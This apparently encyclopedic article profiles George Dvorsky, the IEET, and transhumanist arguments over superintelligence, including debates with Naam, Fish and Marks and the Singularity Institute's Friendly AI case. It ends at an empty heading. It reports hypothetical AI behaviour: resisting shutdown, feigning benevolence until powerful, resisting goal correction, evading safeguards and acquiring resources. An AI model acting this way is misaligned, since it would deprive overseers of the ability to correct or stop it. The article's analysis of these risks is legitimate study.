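# George Dvorsky, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the transhumanist debate over superintelligence

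## Dvorsky, James Hughes and the institute they led

George Dvorsky (born 1970) is a Canadian futurist and science journalist who has chaired the board of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a small American think tank that grew out of the transhumanist movement. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. Dvorsky also wrote for io9 and Gizmodo, popular websites about science, technology and science fiction, where he warned a large audience that artificial intelligence could become dangerous. His warnings contrast with transhumanists' reputation as technology enthusiasts and with the views of his long-time colleague James Hughes, the IEET's executive director, who had little patience with the more apocalyptic AI warnings.

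In this debate, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. Narrow AI is more limited, like a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. The Singularity is the point at which machines exceed human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. Authors define it differently, so two people who both expect it can disagree about most of what will happen. Some mean a chain reaction in which each AI designs a better one, while others mean little more than technological change in general becoming too fast for anyone to follow.

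Transhumanists have split over politics and priorities, forming three camps relevant here. The extropians take their name from the principles of extropy, a program of open-ended self-improvement and expansion that the philosopher Max More drew up around 1990. Early extropians leaned libertarian, trusting individuals and markets with powerful technology and distrusting the state.

Singularitarians expect smarter-than-human AI to transform the world, and they consider it a priority to shape how that happens. Their best-known organization was the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

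Technoprogressives hold that technology liberates people when democratic bodies regulate it and when societies share its benefits and risks fairly. Hughes also argued for a version of this view that joins transhumanism to social democracy, which he called democratic transhumanism. The IEET is technoprogressive, and its *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) places technoprogressives between two groups of opponents. One is a loose "bioconservative" coalition of religious conservatives, some bioethicists and environmentalists, and left-wing critics of biotechnology, which wants to forbid human enhancement. The other group is technophiles who reject regulation on principle.

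These labels describe tendencies more than memberships, and many people fit two of them. Nick Bostrom, for example, co-founded the technoprogressives' think tank and wrote one of the best-known books on the dangers of superintelligence.

### How the institute began

Bostrom and Hughes founded the IEET in 2004. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher with a background in physics, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. In 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, the movement's main membership body, later renamed Humanity+. He later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, so he gave the IEET academic standing and an early interest in catastrophes that could end civilization. Hughes, an American sociologist who had worked in medical ethics at the University of Chicago, was responsible for most of the IEET's political program. He served as the World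 Transhumanist Association's executive director from 2004 to 2006, and in November 2004 he published *Citizen Cyborg*, a book on why democratic societies should respond to human enhancement.

The association recruited members and chapters, while the IEET worked on policy. Edge's *Nick Bostrom*, an undated biographical note, puts the association's membership at about 4,400. In a letter to supporters that the IEET (2016) published as *A New Focus for the IEET*, Hughes explained that he and his colleagues had wanted a "left-of-center policy think tank" that would work in tandem with the association. They gathered transhumanists who broadly agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods. Hughes credited these seemingly loose criteria with limiting political infighting, so they must have kept some people out. The founders also deliberately left the word "transhumanism"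 out of the institute's name because Hughes wanted intellectuals from outside the movement to be able to take part without inheriting its stigma.

In 2006 the IEET launched four programs. "Securing the Future" was to identify threats to the future of civilization and argue for global solutions. "Rights of the Person" aimed to broaden the concept of human rights. "Longer, Better Lives" argued for extending healthy lifespans and answered objections. "Envisioning the Future" collected images of posthuman life and non-human intelligence from science fiction and popular culture, and examined them with artists and critics. Hughes had started another project, Cyborg Buddha, with Dvorsky and Mike Latorra in 2005. It examined what neurotechnology might do for moral behavior and spiritual life.

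The first of these programs bears most directly on Dvorsky's later writing. By Hughes's account in the IEET letter, hundreds of organizations in the 2000s already worked on particular dangers such as nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and asteroids, but they neglected improbable future threats, including those from technologies that did not yet exist. The IEET treated technology as both a source of such risks and a possible means of reducing them. A member of the institute could therefore worry about machine intelligence without departing from its position. The later disagreement was over how probable the danger was and what kind of institution should deal with it.

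Hughes admitted in the same letter that the IEET's agenda suited an organization with a budget of several million dollars, and that the IEET was "scraping by" on a few tens of thousands a year. "By trying to do too much, we did everything a little less well," he wrote. He also thought that better-funded organizations had overtaken the IEET in several areas, including catastrophic risk, where Bostrom's Oxford institute had by then put AI on the international agenda. He proposed dropping the broad program and concentrating on building technoprogressivism as a political tendency.

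### Dvorsky's offices

Dvorsky came to the IEET through local transhumanist organizing. He co-founded the Toronto Transhumanist Association, became its president, and chaired the committee that organized TransVision 2004, the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference, at the University of Toronto. In *The Transhumans Are Coming!*, Reason magazine's Bailey (2004) put the attendance at about 125 philosophers, researchers and "techno-visionaries". The performance artist Stelarc stood in front of a giant computer-generated version of his own head, which used the chatbot ALICE to answer the audience's questions in a booming voice.

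Dvorsky sat on the association's board from 2004 to 2006. A biography at World Transformed adds a second term, from 2008 to 2010, which other short biographies leave out. He started at the IEET as a fellow. *Virtual Cybergoths and Vegans* (2006), an IEET notice for an interview about virtual worlds and veganism, gives him that title and calls him a "Toronto-based technoprogressive". By February 2011 he was on the IEET's board.

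No available source gives the date Dvorsky became chair, but it was between December 2011 and January 2013, and more likely than not in the first half of 2012. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) announced on December 16, 2011 that Bostrom would step down after six years as chairman. Hughes named a new managing director in the same notice, but no new chair. The IEET's *George Dvorsky guest blogging on io9* (2012) still called Dvorsky "Board Director" in April 2012, which is only weak evidence that he was not yet chair, since a chair is also a director. io9's editors called him chair of the board when they introduced him as a new staff writer, probably in June 2012. The earliest firmly dated use of the title is in the IEET's *Journalism, Human Enhancement & The Singularity* (2013), from January 18 of that year.

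Dvorsky is probably still chair, but only the IEET's own *Board of Directors* page confirms it for 2026. In August 2026, the page listed him first and said that he "currently serves" as chair. At least one online encyclopedia describes his chairmanship in the past tense but gives no end date or successor. The institute's page deserves more weight, and it has some support elsewhere. In a May newsletter, the IEET (2026) identifies RJ Eskow, David Wood and PJ Manney as board members, and all three appear on the page with Dvorsky. Still, a small organization's website can be out of date. An undated IEET leadership page describes the managing director, Steven Umbrello, as still working on his doctorate, whereas the institute's 2024 report calls him Dr. Umbrello.

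The IEET's chair and executive director do different work, and confusing them leads to mistakes about who believed what. Hughes is the executive director. He announced Bostrom's departure, proposed the change of course in 2016, and signed the letter asking supporters whether they wished to follow. The chair heads the board, and the position seems to have been a part-time one for people with other jobs. Bostrom held it while he ran a research institute at Oxford, and Hughes thanked him for "guidance and support" rather than management. Dvorsky held it alongside paid work, first as director of operations at Commune Media, a marketing firm, and then as a journalist. The Space Show's *George Dvorsky*, an undated biography for a radio program, describes him as a senior staff reporter at Gizmodo, where he covered the space industry, astronomy, archaeology and anthropology.

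Dvorsky and Hughes did not write most of what appeared under the institute's name. For years the website carried essays by dozens of fellows, affiliate scholars and other contributors, and the managing director recruited the writers and edited their work. These contributors disagreed with one another, often sharply, and some did not consider themselves transhumanists. An article on the IEET's site is evidence of Dvorsky's or Hughes's views only if he wrote it.

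### Rights for non-human persons

Dvorsky founded the IEET's Rights of Non-Human Persons program and has headed it since its launch on February 11, 2011. The program is based on the view that a person is any being with certain mental traits, whether or not it is human. The mission statement the IEET published at the launch includes self-awareness, intentionality and creativity among these traits. It names great apes, elephants, parrots, and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as animals that show characteristics consistent with personhood.

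Dvorsky wanted this to lead to a change in law. In an article on the site that is now Gizmodo, he argued that whales, dolphins, elephants and all great apes should become legal persons and cease to be property. He thought only that status would protect them from undue confinement and experimentation. He pointed to India, which had in principle recognized dolphins as persons and had banned them from aquatic theme parks, and said that the program sought much more. He also announced the speakers for Personhood Beyond the Human, a conference that the IEET co-hosted at Yale University in December 2013. They included the philosopher Peter Singer and the novelist David Brin.

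An animal advocate can ask why a dolphin should have rights that a pig does not, given that both suffer. The IEET published the reply that all animals can suffer but not equally, that some are more open to emotional and existential distress, that personhood is a spectrum, and that rights will in practice expand step by step. Wesley J. Smith, a conservative American lawyer, objected that humans are exceptional and that raising the status of animals could lower that of people. The IEET's reply depends on ranking minds by their capacities, which many animal advocates reject, and a critic like Smith will not accept capacities as the test at all.

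In the same reply, the IEET mentions advanced artificial intelligence as a possible further case. This follows from the premise, because a test of mental traits applies regardless of what a mind is made of. Under Dvorsky's program, a future machine could therefore count as a holder of rights, while as a journalist he was warning that such a machine might be a threat. These positions are compatible, since human beings are persons and can also be dangerous.

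### The institute today

Since 2022 the IEET has done much of its research with the Applied Ethics Center at the University of Massachusetts Boston, where Hughes is also an associate provost. A bequest from a trust set up by the late Klaus Otten made this possible. According to the IEET, it began receiving the money in 2020 and had received more than half of an expected million dollars by June 2024. The trust restricts the funds to work on the ethics and policy of artificial intelligence and human enhancement, which partly explains why those two subjects now dominate the institute's research.

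The partners pay for postdoctoral fellows. The first, Alec Stubbs, worked from 2022 to 2024 on automation and the future of work. The IEET's *Research Programs* page lists the policies under study, including a shorter working week, a federal jobs guarantee and a universal basic income, as well as the question of whether a world with less work would also have less meaning. Cody Turner followed in 2024 with a project on AI, brain-computer interfaces and personal identity. The newest program, from 2026 to 2028, covers autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. One of its fellows, Joseph Chapa, testified on that subject before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives in September 2026, according to the UMass Boston Applied Ethics Center's *The Ethics of Emerging Technologies*. Research on human enhancement is based at the University of Turin, under Umbrello,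 and has produced a book series on the politics of enhancement.

Hughes does most of the writing on democracy. In an April 2026 talk that the IEET summarized for its subscribers, he argued that the technologies behind digital authoritarianism could also support a more participatory politics. He called for AI as a public utility, "universal basic compute" (a guaranteed share of computing power for everyone) and enough redistribution to stop the rich from capturing the tools. This is recognizably the 2004 program applied to newer technology. The Boston center's page does not list Dvorsky as an author or speaker, which is consistent with a chair who leaves the research to others.

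The IEET now focuses less on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its mission still includes reducing catastrophic risks, but none of its four research programs is about superintelligence. In May 2026, Hughes was due to return to the subject in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recording a live podcast on AI and existential risk with Nir Eisikovits of the Applied Ethics Center.

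## Dvorsky's argument that superintelligence is dangerous

Dvorsky made his case in articles for io9 and Gizmodo, the latest of them from 2021. Many are partly interviews, so a reader has to separate his views from those of the researchers he quotes. He never laid the argument out step by step, but the articles taken together contain five main premises:

1. Machines can become more intelligent than people. Dvorsky argues for this. In 2016, in Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence is Wrong*, he wrote that brains are biological machines that obey the ordinary laws of physics, and that nothing about them is unknowable.
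2. A machine can do this without being conscious. He supports this too, partly by quoting Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London, who regards intelligence and consciousness as separate things that happen to come together in humans.
3. A general system may improve itself. He offers some support, mostly from other writers.
4. Its speed and scale would then defeat human attempts to correct it. He mostly asserts this, with stock trading as an analogy.
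5. Ordinary computer defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software, would not stop it. He asserts this with one example, Stuxnet, a computer worm that infiltrated the control systems of Iranian nuclear facilities and that he attributes to the United States and Israel.

The point about brains shows at most that superintelligence is possible, but Dvorsky also thought it was coming. In an undated article on myths about the Singularity, carried by Gizmodo Australia, he wrote that large corporations and the military would probably build it, because both have strong incentives to develop ever more capable systems. He expected it to resemble a vastly more powerful Watson or Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing and chess-playing computers, with "nobody home", so he considered the objection that no one knows how to build a conscious machine irrelevant.

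Self-improvement matters most to the argument because it turns a clever machine into one far more intelligent than any human. Each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one. In *How Artificial Superintelligence Will Give Birth To Itself*, also carried by Gizmodo Australia, Dvorsky pointed to existing software that writes other software, but he admitted that one of his examples was mostly brute force and that no self-improving AI yet existed. He also printed four reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself, from James Miller, who wrote *Singularity Rising*. Its code might give it no desire to. It might need so much hardware that it could not quickly get more. It might be a copy of a human brain that nobody, including the copy, understood well enough to modify. Or it might avoid changes that put its ultimate goals at risk. This last reason is a weak restraint because, as Miller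 noted, an AI could run on faster processors or acquire better hardware without changing its goals.

Stuxnet is reasonable evidence that skilled attackers can defeat ordinary defences, and a more skilled machine could presumably do so too. But Stuxnet does not show that every defence would fail and, as Dvorsky noted in 2016, it was not AI.

Even if all five premises are true, the unstoppable machine they describe might still be harmless. Dvorsky needs a further premise about its goals, and his 2016 article contains the best material for one. The philosopher David Chalmers had considered Kant's idea that intelligence and morality go together, in which case a superintelligence might also be supremely moral. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered that there are many smart war criminals. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected that a machine that knew its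 destructive plan came from a design error, and carried it out anyway, would be too illogical ever to have become dangerous. Armstrong's colleague Peter McIntyre replied that people understand what mice want and still keep them out of the house. A superintelligence could likewise understand human wishes without sharing them.

McIntyre's reply successfully rebuts Loosemore, because ignoring someone's wishes involves no contradiction. But it shows only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and gives little indication of how likely one is. Dvorsky's conclusion that year was suitably modest: "There's no guarantee that AI will destroy us".

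### Narrow AI and the Flash Crash

Dvorsky also worried about the years before any superintelligence. In the 2013 Gizmodo article *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, he warned that narrow AI could fail disastrously because it combines great power in one domain with a complete lack of common sense. He imagined such systems disabling an electricity grid, crashing the world economy or misdirecting vehicles. He thought such a disaster would be containable, "but just barely", and that the main problem would be the speed of the damage.

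Dvorsky's first example was the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, wrote a program to measure the size of the internet, and it spread to thousands of computers and disrupted them for days. His second example was Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but answered "What is Toronto?" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities". The project's lead researcher, David Ferrucci, said he did not know why Watson got particular questions right or wrong. Dvorsky concluded that people cannot anticipate a system's mistakes if they cannot explain how it gets things right.

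To illustrate speed, Dvorsky used the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and rebounded within minutes. By his account, it began at 2:45 on May 5, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell more than 1,000 points (about 9%) in around five minutes, and $1 trillion in market value briefly vanished.

Dvorsky's date is wrong, and his other figures need some correction. The crash happened on May 6, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The report puts the Dow's low at 9,872.57 and its close at 10,520.32, down 347.68 points on the day. The low was about 995 points, or 9.2%, below the previous close, so Dvorsky's totals are nearly right. However, the market had been falling since the morning, and the fall within five minutes was a little over 5%,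 not the full amount he gave. He also called it the biggest one-day point decline, which can only refer to the low, since the Dow recovered most of the loss by the close. His trillion dollars matches the figure in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the regulators' final report on how the crash happened. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their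 holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

Dvorsky fairly summarized the algorithms' role when he wrote that they had worsened the decline. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, was more exact. He wrote in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that high-frequency traders did not seem to have directly caused the wave of selling, but that they "did ride that wave down". He also found that many firms had stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% at one point, and so few people were willing to buy that the price fell another 13 points before recovering.

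The crash is good evidence for Dvorsky's claim about speed. A crude selling rule and other firms' trading programs produced a result that nobody had chosen, and experienced professionals could not make sense of it in time. But the crash is poor evidence about superintelligence, because it required no great intelligence, and none of the programs improved itself or tried to prevent anyone from stopping it. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilized when trading resumed. A fast safeguard can therefore contain this kind of failure, at least when the failing system is not trying to get around it. Dvorsky himself thought flash crashes might never cause an economic disaster, and he used them to illustrate how fast other critical systems could become.

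### The 2013 forecast

In the same article Dvorsky wrote that the first true AI catastrophe was "still several decades off", because infrastructure was not yet connected enough to allow one. He expected the world to be vulnerable by the 2040s, "if not sooner".

Dvorsky never defined a catastrophe exactly, but his examples suggest a system that escapes control and does enormous damage before anyone understands what is happening. He explicitly included disasters caused by deliberate attacks.

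Dvorsky's forecast is very hard to disprove because he predicted only that the world would be vulnerable by the 2040s, "if not sooner." An earlier disaster would fit the forecast, and a 2040s without one would not refute it. His own evidence also suggests that some of the vulnerability already existed when he wrote. He noted in the article that Stuxnet had got into the software running Iranian nuclear centrifuges, although he considered it a weak preview of what later programs would do.

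### The debate with Ramez Naam

In 2014 Dvorsky debated the Singularity with Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer who taught at Singularity University. Although Naam's novels include brain implants and uploaded minds, he had argued in a post that February that the word "Singularity" had shifted and weakened in meaning, and that the event was not imminent by any definition. *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2014) quotes the post. Dvorsky contacted Naam after an article in *Popular Science* dismissed the Singularity as a matter of faith and described Naam as a skeptic, and the two published their exchange in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*

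Dvorsky opened by saying he was "absolutely convinced" that machine superintelligence would eventually arrive, and he asked Naam to explain his doubts. Naam answered that smarter-than-human machines were certainly possible in principle but much harder to build than enthusiasts believed, since most AI research had nothing to do with general reasoning. He also objected to the word "singularity", which in mathematics means a point where a value goes to infinity, as when one divides by zero. A machine twice as smart as a person would be remarkable, he argued, but that would not enable it to make itself infinitely smart.

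Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming infinity, only that machine intelligence would reach a very high level in a short time. People in the field call this a fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too quick for people to correct mistakes. He added that human-like reasoning was unnecessary, because a growing population of narrow expert systems, some of them copying themselves, competing for resources or designing better systems, could collectively exceed people in many domains. This was a significant change in his view of narrow AI. In 2013 he had treated it as a containable danger that comes before the Singularity, but in the debate he treated it as a route to superintelligence. He did not explain how a collection of narrow skills would add up to a general one.

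Naam next said that if the claim was not about infinity, people should stop using the word, which meant different things to different speakers and had acquired an almost religious aura. He then made his best argument, that nature works against fast takeoffs because extra computing power helps little with many interesting problems. His example was NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing tasks. For the hardest of these, the best known methods take a number of steps that grows roughly like 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. Doubling the computing power therefore increases the size of problem one can solve by only one unit, and multiplying it by a thousand increases it by about ten. Naam saw a similar pattern in drug development, where progress had been slowing exponentially.

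He also pointed out that some technology, such as spam, malware and high-frequency trading, was already out of control, and that people had built filters and firewalls to manage it. In his view, corporations were already a kind of semi-autonomous superhuman intelligence, and they had not gone through a fast takeoff.

Dvorsky conceded a good deal in response. He had understood "Singularity" to mean an event horizon, a point beyond which no one can predict, and he thought the word acceptable in that restricted sense. But it had gathered so much baggage that he would now replace it with something like "Machine Intelligence Explosion". He was "still on the fence" about a fast takeoff. He sounds much surer in his article on Singularity myths, where he describes a single system that "suddenly goes off the deep-end" while people stand by and watch.

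Dvorsky still held that superintelligence is dangerous. He suggested that running many processors in parallel could make up for a shortage of computing power, but this does not answer Naam, because a thousand processors increase computing power only a thousandfold. His better reply was that once an AI passes a certain threshold, it can do serious damage quickly without much more computing power. Naam's mathematics limits how fast a machine can keep improving at certain problems, but it does not show that the limit is near human ability, and people themselves handle hard problems with approximations. Dvorsky had no answer to the point about corporations.

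Dvorsky said that an AI could hack, reverse-engineer or co-opt defences against it. He also said that military and commercial competition would keep making AI more powerful. He mentioned growing all advanced AI from a safe "seed", but thought it would be extremely difficult to build one and to make other developers use it.

Naam agreed about the arms race. Radio links to drones are easy to jam and human reflexes are slow, so the first country with autonomous drones would have an advantage. He also agreed that connecting everyday devices to the internet makes them vulnerable, but he proposed resilience instead of perfect security. If people distribute a technology in the right way, it can help them survive the risks it creates. Cheap genetic sequencing, for example, might help terrorists make biological weapons, but it also helps doctors identify new viruses quickly, and vaccine makers might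 one day respond on the spot.

This argument is persuasive for dangers that arrive in stages and leave survivors to learn from them, but weaker for a machine that gets far ahead before anyone can respond, which is the case Dvorsky feared most. The two men held similar views on narrow AI. Dvorsky had ended his 2013 article by calling for systems that were "secure, smart, and resilient".

### Greg Fish on the 2016 article

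Greg Fish, a technology blogger, had already argued with Dvorsky on two episodes of a skeptics' radio program. In Weird Things' *when every myth you're trying to debunk isn't actually wrong…*, he attacked Dvorsky's 2016 article, mainly for its answer to the "myth" that people will never create human-like AI. Dvorsky had written that computers already matched or exceeded people at chess, Go, stock trading and conversation, and that it was "only a matter of time" before they excelled at nearly everything.

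Fish replied that computers should be expected to do well at games, which have fixed rules and well-defined answers. Such a program fails at a task it has not trained for, while a person works out what to do. He was right that winning at Go does not show that general intelligence is near, and Dvorsky's own warnings about narrow AI depend on the difference between narrow and general intelligence. But Fish had little to say against the stronger argument, that brains are physical machines. He called it a mantra and complained that scientists cannot define intelligence. The lack of a definition is a reason to use the term carefully, but it does not show that machines must stay below the human level. His prediction that AI was on its way to being "a glorified calculator, search engine, and workflow supervisor" has held up poorly, since general-purpose models now write software and produce original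 mathematics.

Fish also complained that Dvorsky left out the programmers. People wrote the software that beat other people, he said, and praising the program is like praising a hockey puck for scoring. His point about credit is fair but has little bearing on safety, because programmers do not always know what their programs will do, as Ferrucci's remarks about Watson show.

Finally, Fish accepted that someone could write a dangerous AI but thought people would probably still be able to shut it down. He gave no real argument for this. By contrast, McIntyre argues in the 2016 Gizmodo article that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it could not then achieve the goal. Whether a given machine could prevent a shutdown depends on how capable it is and what its operators have connected it to.

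### The 2021 article and Robert Marks's reply

Dvorsky's tone had darkened by 2021. "I'm confident that machine intelligence will be our final undoing," he wrote in *How an Artificial Superintelligence Might Actually Destroy Humanity*, which Gizmodo Australia also ran. He was replying to the objection that a very smart computer would have neither the means nor the motive to end humanity.

Dvorsky argued that a superintelligence could do harm without hating anyone, by carrying out a reasonable-sounding instruction with disastrous literalness. If asked for an efficient way to collect solar energy, for example, it might devote the whole planet's resources to the task. Susan Schneider, who directs the Center for the Future Mind, told him that teaching it morality would be difficult because philosophers do not agree on a moral theory to teach. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested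 that a superintelligence could earn money, buy computing power and hire people to act for it. Dvorsky added that armed forces and markets were already removing humans from fast decisions, and that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown how badly societies handle a global threat, even one without intelligence. He ended by suggesting that the only option might be a worldwide ban on developing AI close to superintelligence, which he called "unlikely but probably necessary".

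Dvorsky meets the objection his article addresses by describing plausible motives and means, but he does not justify the confidence of his opening sentence. Nearly every step of his argument concerns what a superintelligence could do, and he gave no new evidence to explain why he moved from "no guarantee" in 2016 to near certainty five years later.

It is also Dvorsky's most recent statement on AI risk that is easy to find. He may well have said more since, but Gizmodo's author page, which listed him as senior editor for science in May 2026, gives his subjects as futurism, spaceflight, bioethics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

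Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, called the article one of the most irresponsible pieces on AI he had read in five years. In Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, he insisted that AI "is and will remain a tool", like fire or electricity. Tools can do harm, but people learn to make them safe, as they did with electricity by adding circuit breakers that trip when someone sticks a fork into a wall socket.

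Dvorsky calls it ridiculous to think that a superintelligence would lack the means or motive to do harm. Marks begins by misreading him as saying that it is ridiculous to think superintelligence impossible, an objection Dvorsky had set aside. Still, Marks identifies a real weakness, because the 2021 article only asks readers to "imagine" systems with intelligence equal to or far greater than a human's and gives no argument that such systems are possible.

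Marks's own case for impossibility rests on three ideas. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word, and concluded that computers do not understand either. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord proposed the Lovelace test of whether a machine can be truly creative, and Marks was sure that no machine would ever pass it.

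Even if Searle's argument is correct, it does not refute Dvorsky's, because Dvorsky expected superintelligence to have no inner life. A machine that does not understand what it is doing can still do serious damage, as the selling program did in 2010. Penrose's argument would matter more, because it implies a limit on what machines can achieve, but it is highly disputed. Marks's confidence about creativity is harder to share now that AI systems have produced original proofs.

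Marks's comparison with electricity deserves more attention, because most technologies have become safer in this way. But the comparison fails in one respect, since Dvorsky claimed that a superintelligence might look for a way around its safeguards, which electricity cannot do. Marks also conceded that AI could have "overlooked consequences", so long as no one attributed them to intent within the machine. Most of Dvorsky's examples fit that description, including the machine that ruins the planet while carrying out a request for solar power.

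## How the IEET answered the Singularity Institute

Much of Dvorsky's argument about superintelligence resembles one the Singularity Institute had been making since 2001. Hughes and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, both of whom the IEET published, answered that argument at length. They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but Hughes thought the Singularity Institute had neglected politics, and Goertzel thought it had exaggerated the odds of disaster.

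### The Singularity Institute's case

The Singularity Institute wanted to build "Friendly AI", its term for advanced AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) ruled out any safety measure that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because the AI might later improve far beyond the human level. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, which leaves the machine's own goals as the only lasting protection.

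In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellions of science fiction and argued, as Dvorsky later would, that the more likely danger was an AI's indifference to people. An AI may have other uses for the scarce resources people need. Tests might not reveal the problem in time, because an unsafe AI would have a reason to appear benevolent until it was powerful.

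They admitted that the speed of self-improvement is hard to estimate, because the easiest improvements come first and returns may diminish. They still expected it to be fast, for two reasons. First, if software is the bottleneck, then by the time someone writes the right program there may be enough cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. Second, humans are only the first species able to build a technological civilization, and "possibly" the dumbest that could, so human intelligence is unlikely to be near a ceiling. Superintelligence might therefore arrive before researchers and policymakers had adequate safety measures.

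To explain why an AI would keep its goals, the Singularity Institute used the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he does not want people to die. An AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting its own code should likewise reject changes to its goals. An AI with slightly wrong goals would also resist correcting them, so its designers need to get the goals right before takeoff. The Institute thought human values were too complex for designers to list, and that an AI given the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. It proposed that an AI learn values by observing and questioning people, and then work out what they would ask for if they knew more and thought faster.

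The point about indifference needs few assumptions beyond a very capable machine with the wrong goal. The point about speed is less well supported, because the paper gives reasons to expect fast progress but does not measure how quickly returns would diminish.

### Hughes at the 2007 Singularity Summit

Hughes made his criticisms at the Singularity Institute's own conference, the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on September 8, 2007. About 600 people attended, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The IEET published a transcript of the talk that November.

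Hughes (2007), in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, began with views he shared with his audience. He thought self-willed machines more intelligent than humans were very likely within fifty years. As a sociologist, he already saw organizations as a crude intelligence of that kind, with memory and intentions, though he admitted that he had believed in such machines since he was about twelve and found the reasons later. He also thought the machines were very dangerous, because they could magnify the malice or stupidity of the people who controlled them or develop aims of their own.

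He thought he disagreed with the singularitarians about how alien a machine mind would be. In ten years he had never felt that he and his family's gecko were communicating, although they share much of their evolutionary history. He thought a machine might be even more foreign. It might live at a different speed and try to talk to the New York Stock Exchange or to the bacteria in people's guts. The disagreement was smaller than he suggested, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues also described an enormous range of possible minds. They took that range as a reason to choose one with great care.

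Hughes called Friendly AI a good project but expected it mainly to teach people how to make friendlier humans. He distrusted any attempt to program a single moral theory into a machine. Most people, he said, would press a button to divert a train from five children toward one person, but would refuse to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the same train. A perfect utilitarian would push him. Hughes thought such a person might make a useful soldier, but he would not want to stand next to one on a bridge. This is a sound objection to a machine with a fixed moral theory, but the Singularity Institute did not want to build one either.

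Hughes's other doubt was harder to answer. He argued that motives can drift and that a machine could edit its own. He illustrated this with a cartoon robot that swears on Wikipedia's entry for "Honor" not to kill anyone, then goes off to edit the entry. The Gandhi argument gives a machine a reason not to change its motives, but only if it can predict the effects of every change it makes to itself, and Yudkowsky and colleagues said that it might need to make a million changes in a row without a catastrophic one. The argument also does not help with a machine that has no clear, stable goals to begin with. Nobody had shown how to build stable goals, though Hughes had not shown that they were impossible. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the Singularity Institute, conceded in io9's *Can we build an artificial superintelligence that won't kill us?* that its researchers were still studying toy models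 of the problem, "very far from how a real AI would work".

### The charge of millennialism

Hughes also saw religious habits of thought in the movement, including millennialism, the expectation that a sudden event will sweep away the present world and bring in a perfect one. He did not despise the impulse, and said that his own utopian and apocalyptic moods moved him to political work, but he thought it biased people's judgment. He said Singularitarians would grant that AI might kill everyone and still want to go "full speed ahead". In what he called the "techno-rapture of the nerds", they were confident that a few programmers would make AI friendly and that it would then descend like Jesus with a host of angels.

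He compared it with the fear of nuclear war. In his view, a person who worries about nuclear war and works on arms control is dealing seriously with a real danger, unlike someone who is certain that the war will come or who trusts "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab to save the world.

The charge that singularitarian beliefs resemble religious ones is relevant to how far to trust singularitarians' judgment where evidence is thin, as with the odds of a fast takeoff or the chance that one small team will solve the problem. It doesn't affect whether a superintelligence would be dangerous or how fast software can improve, since such a belief can still be true. Hughes used the charge in roughly this limited way, as a call for self-criticism.

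The accusation that the Singularity Institute assumed a happy ending fits its early years best. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, quotes an essay that Yudkowsky first wrote in 1996, in which he calculated that the Singularity would come in 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner." Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky seemed more excited than frightened then, and that admirers often said he might be the only person alive smart enough to solve the problem of Friendly AI. But Yudkowsky later disowned parts of the essay, and by 2001 he was writing that failure could deprive humanity of its future. The 2010 paper predicted neither a good nor a bad outcome, and Muehlhauser called himself "pretty pessimistic", so by then the accusation was hardly fair.

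### Hughes's alternative

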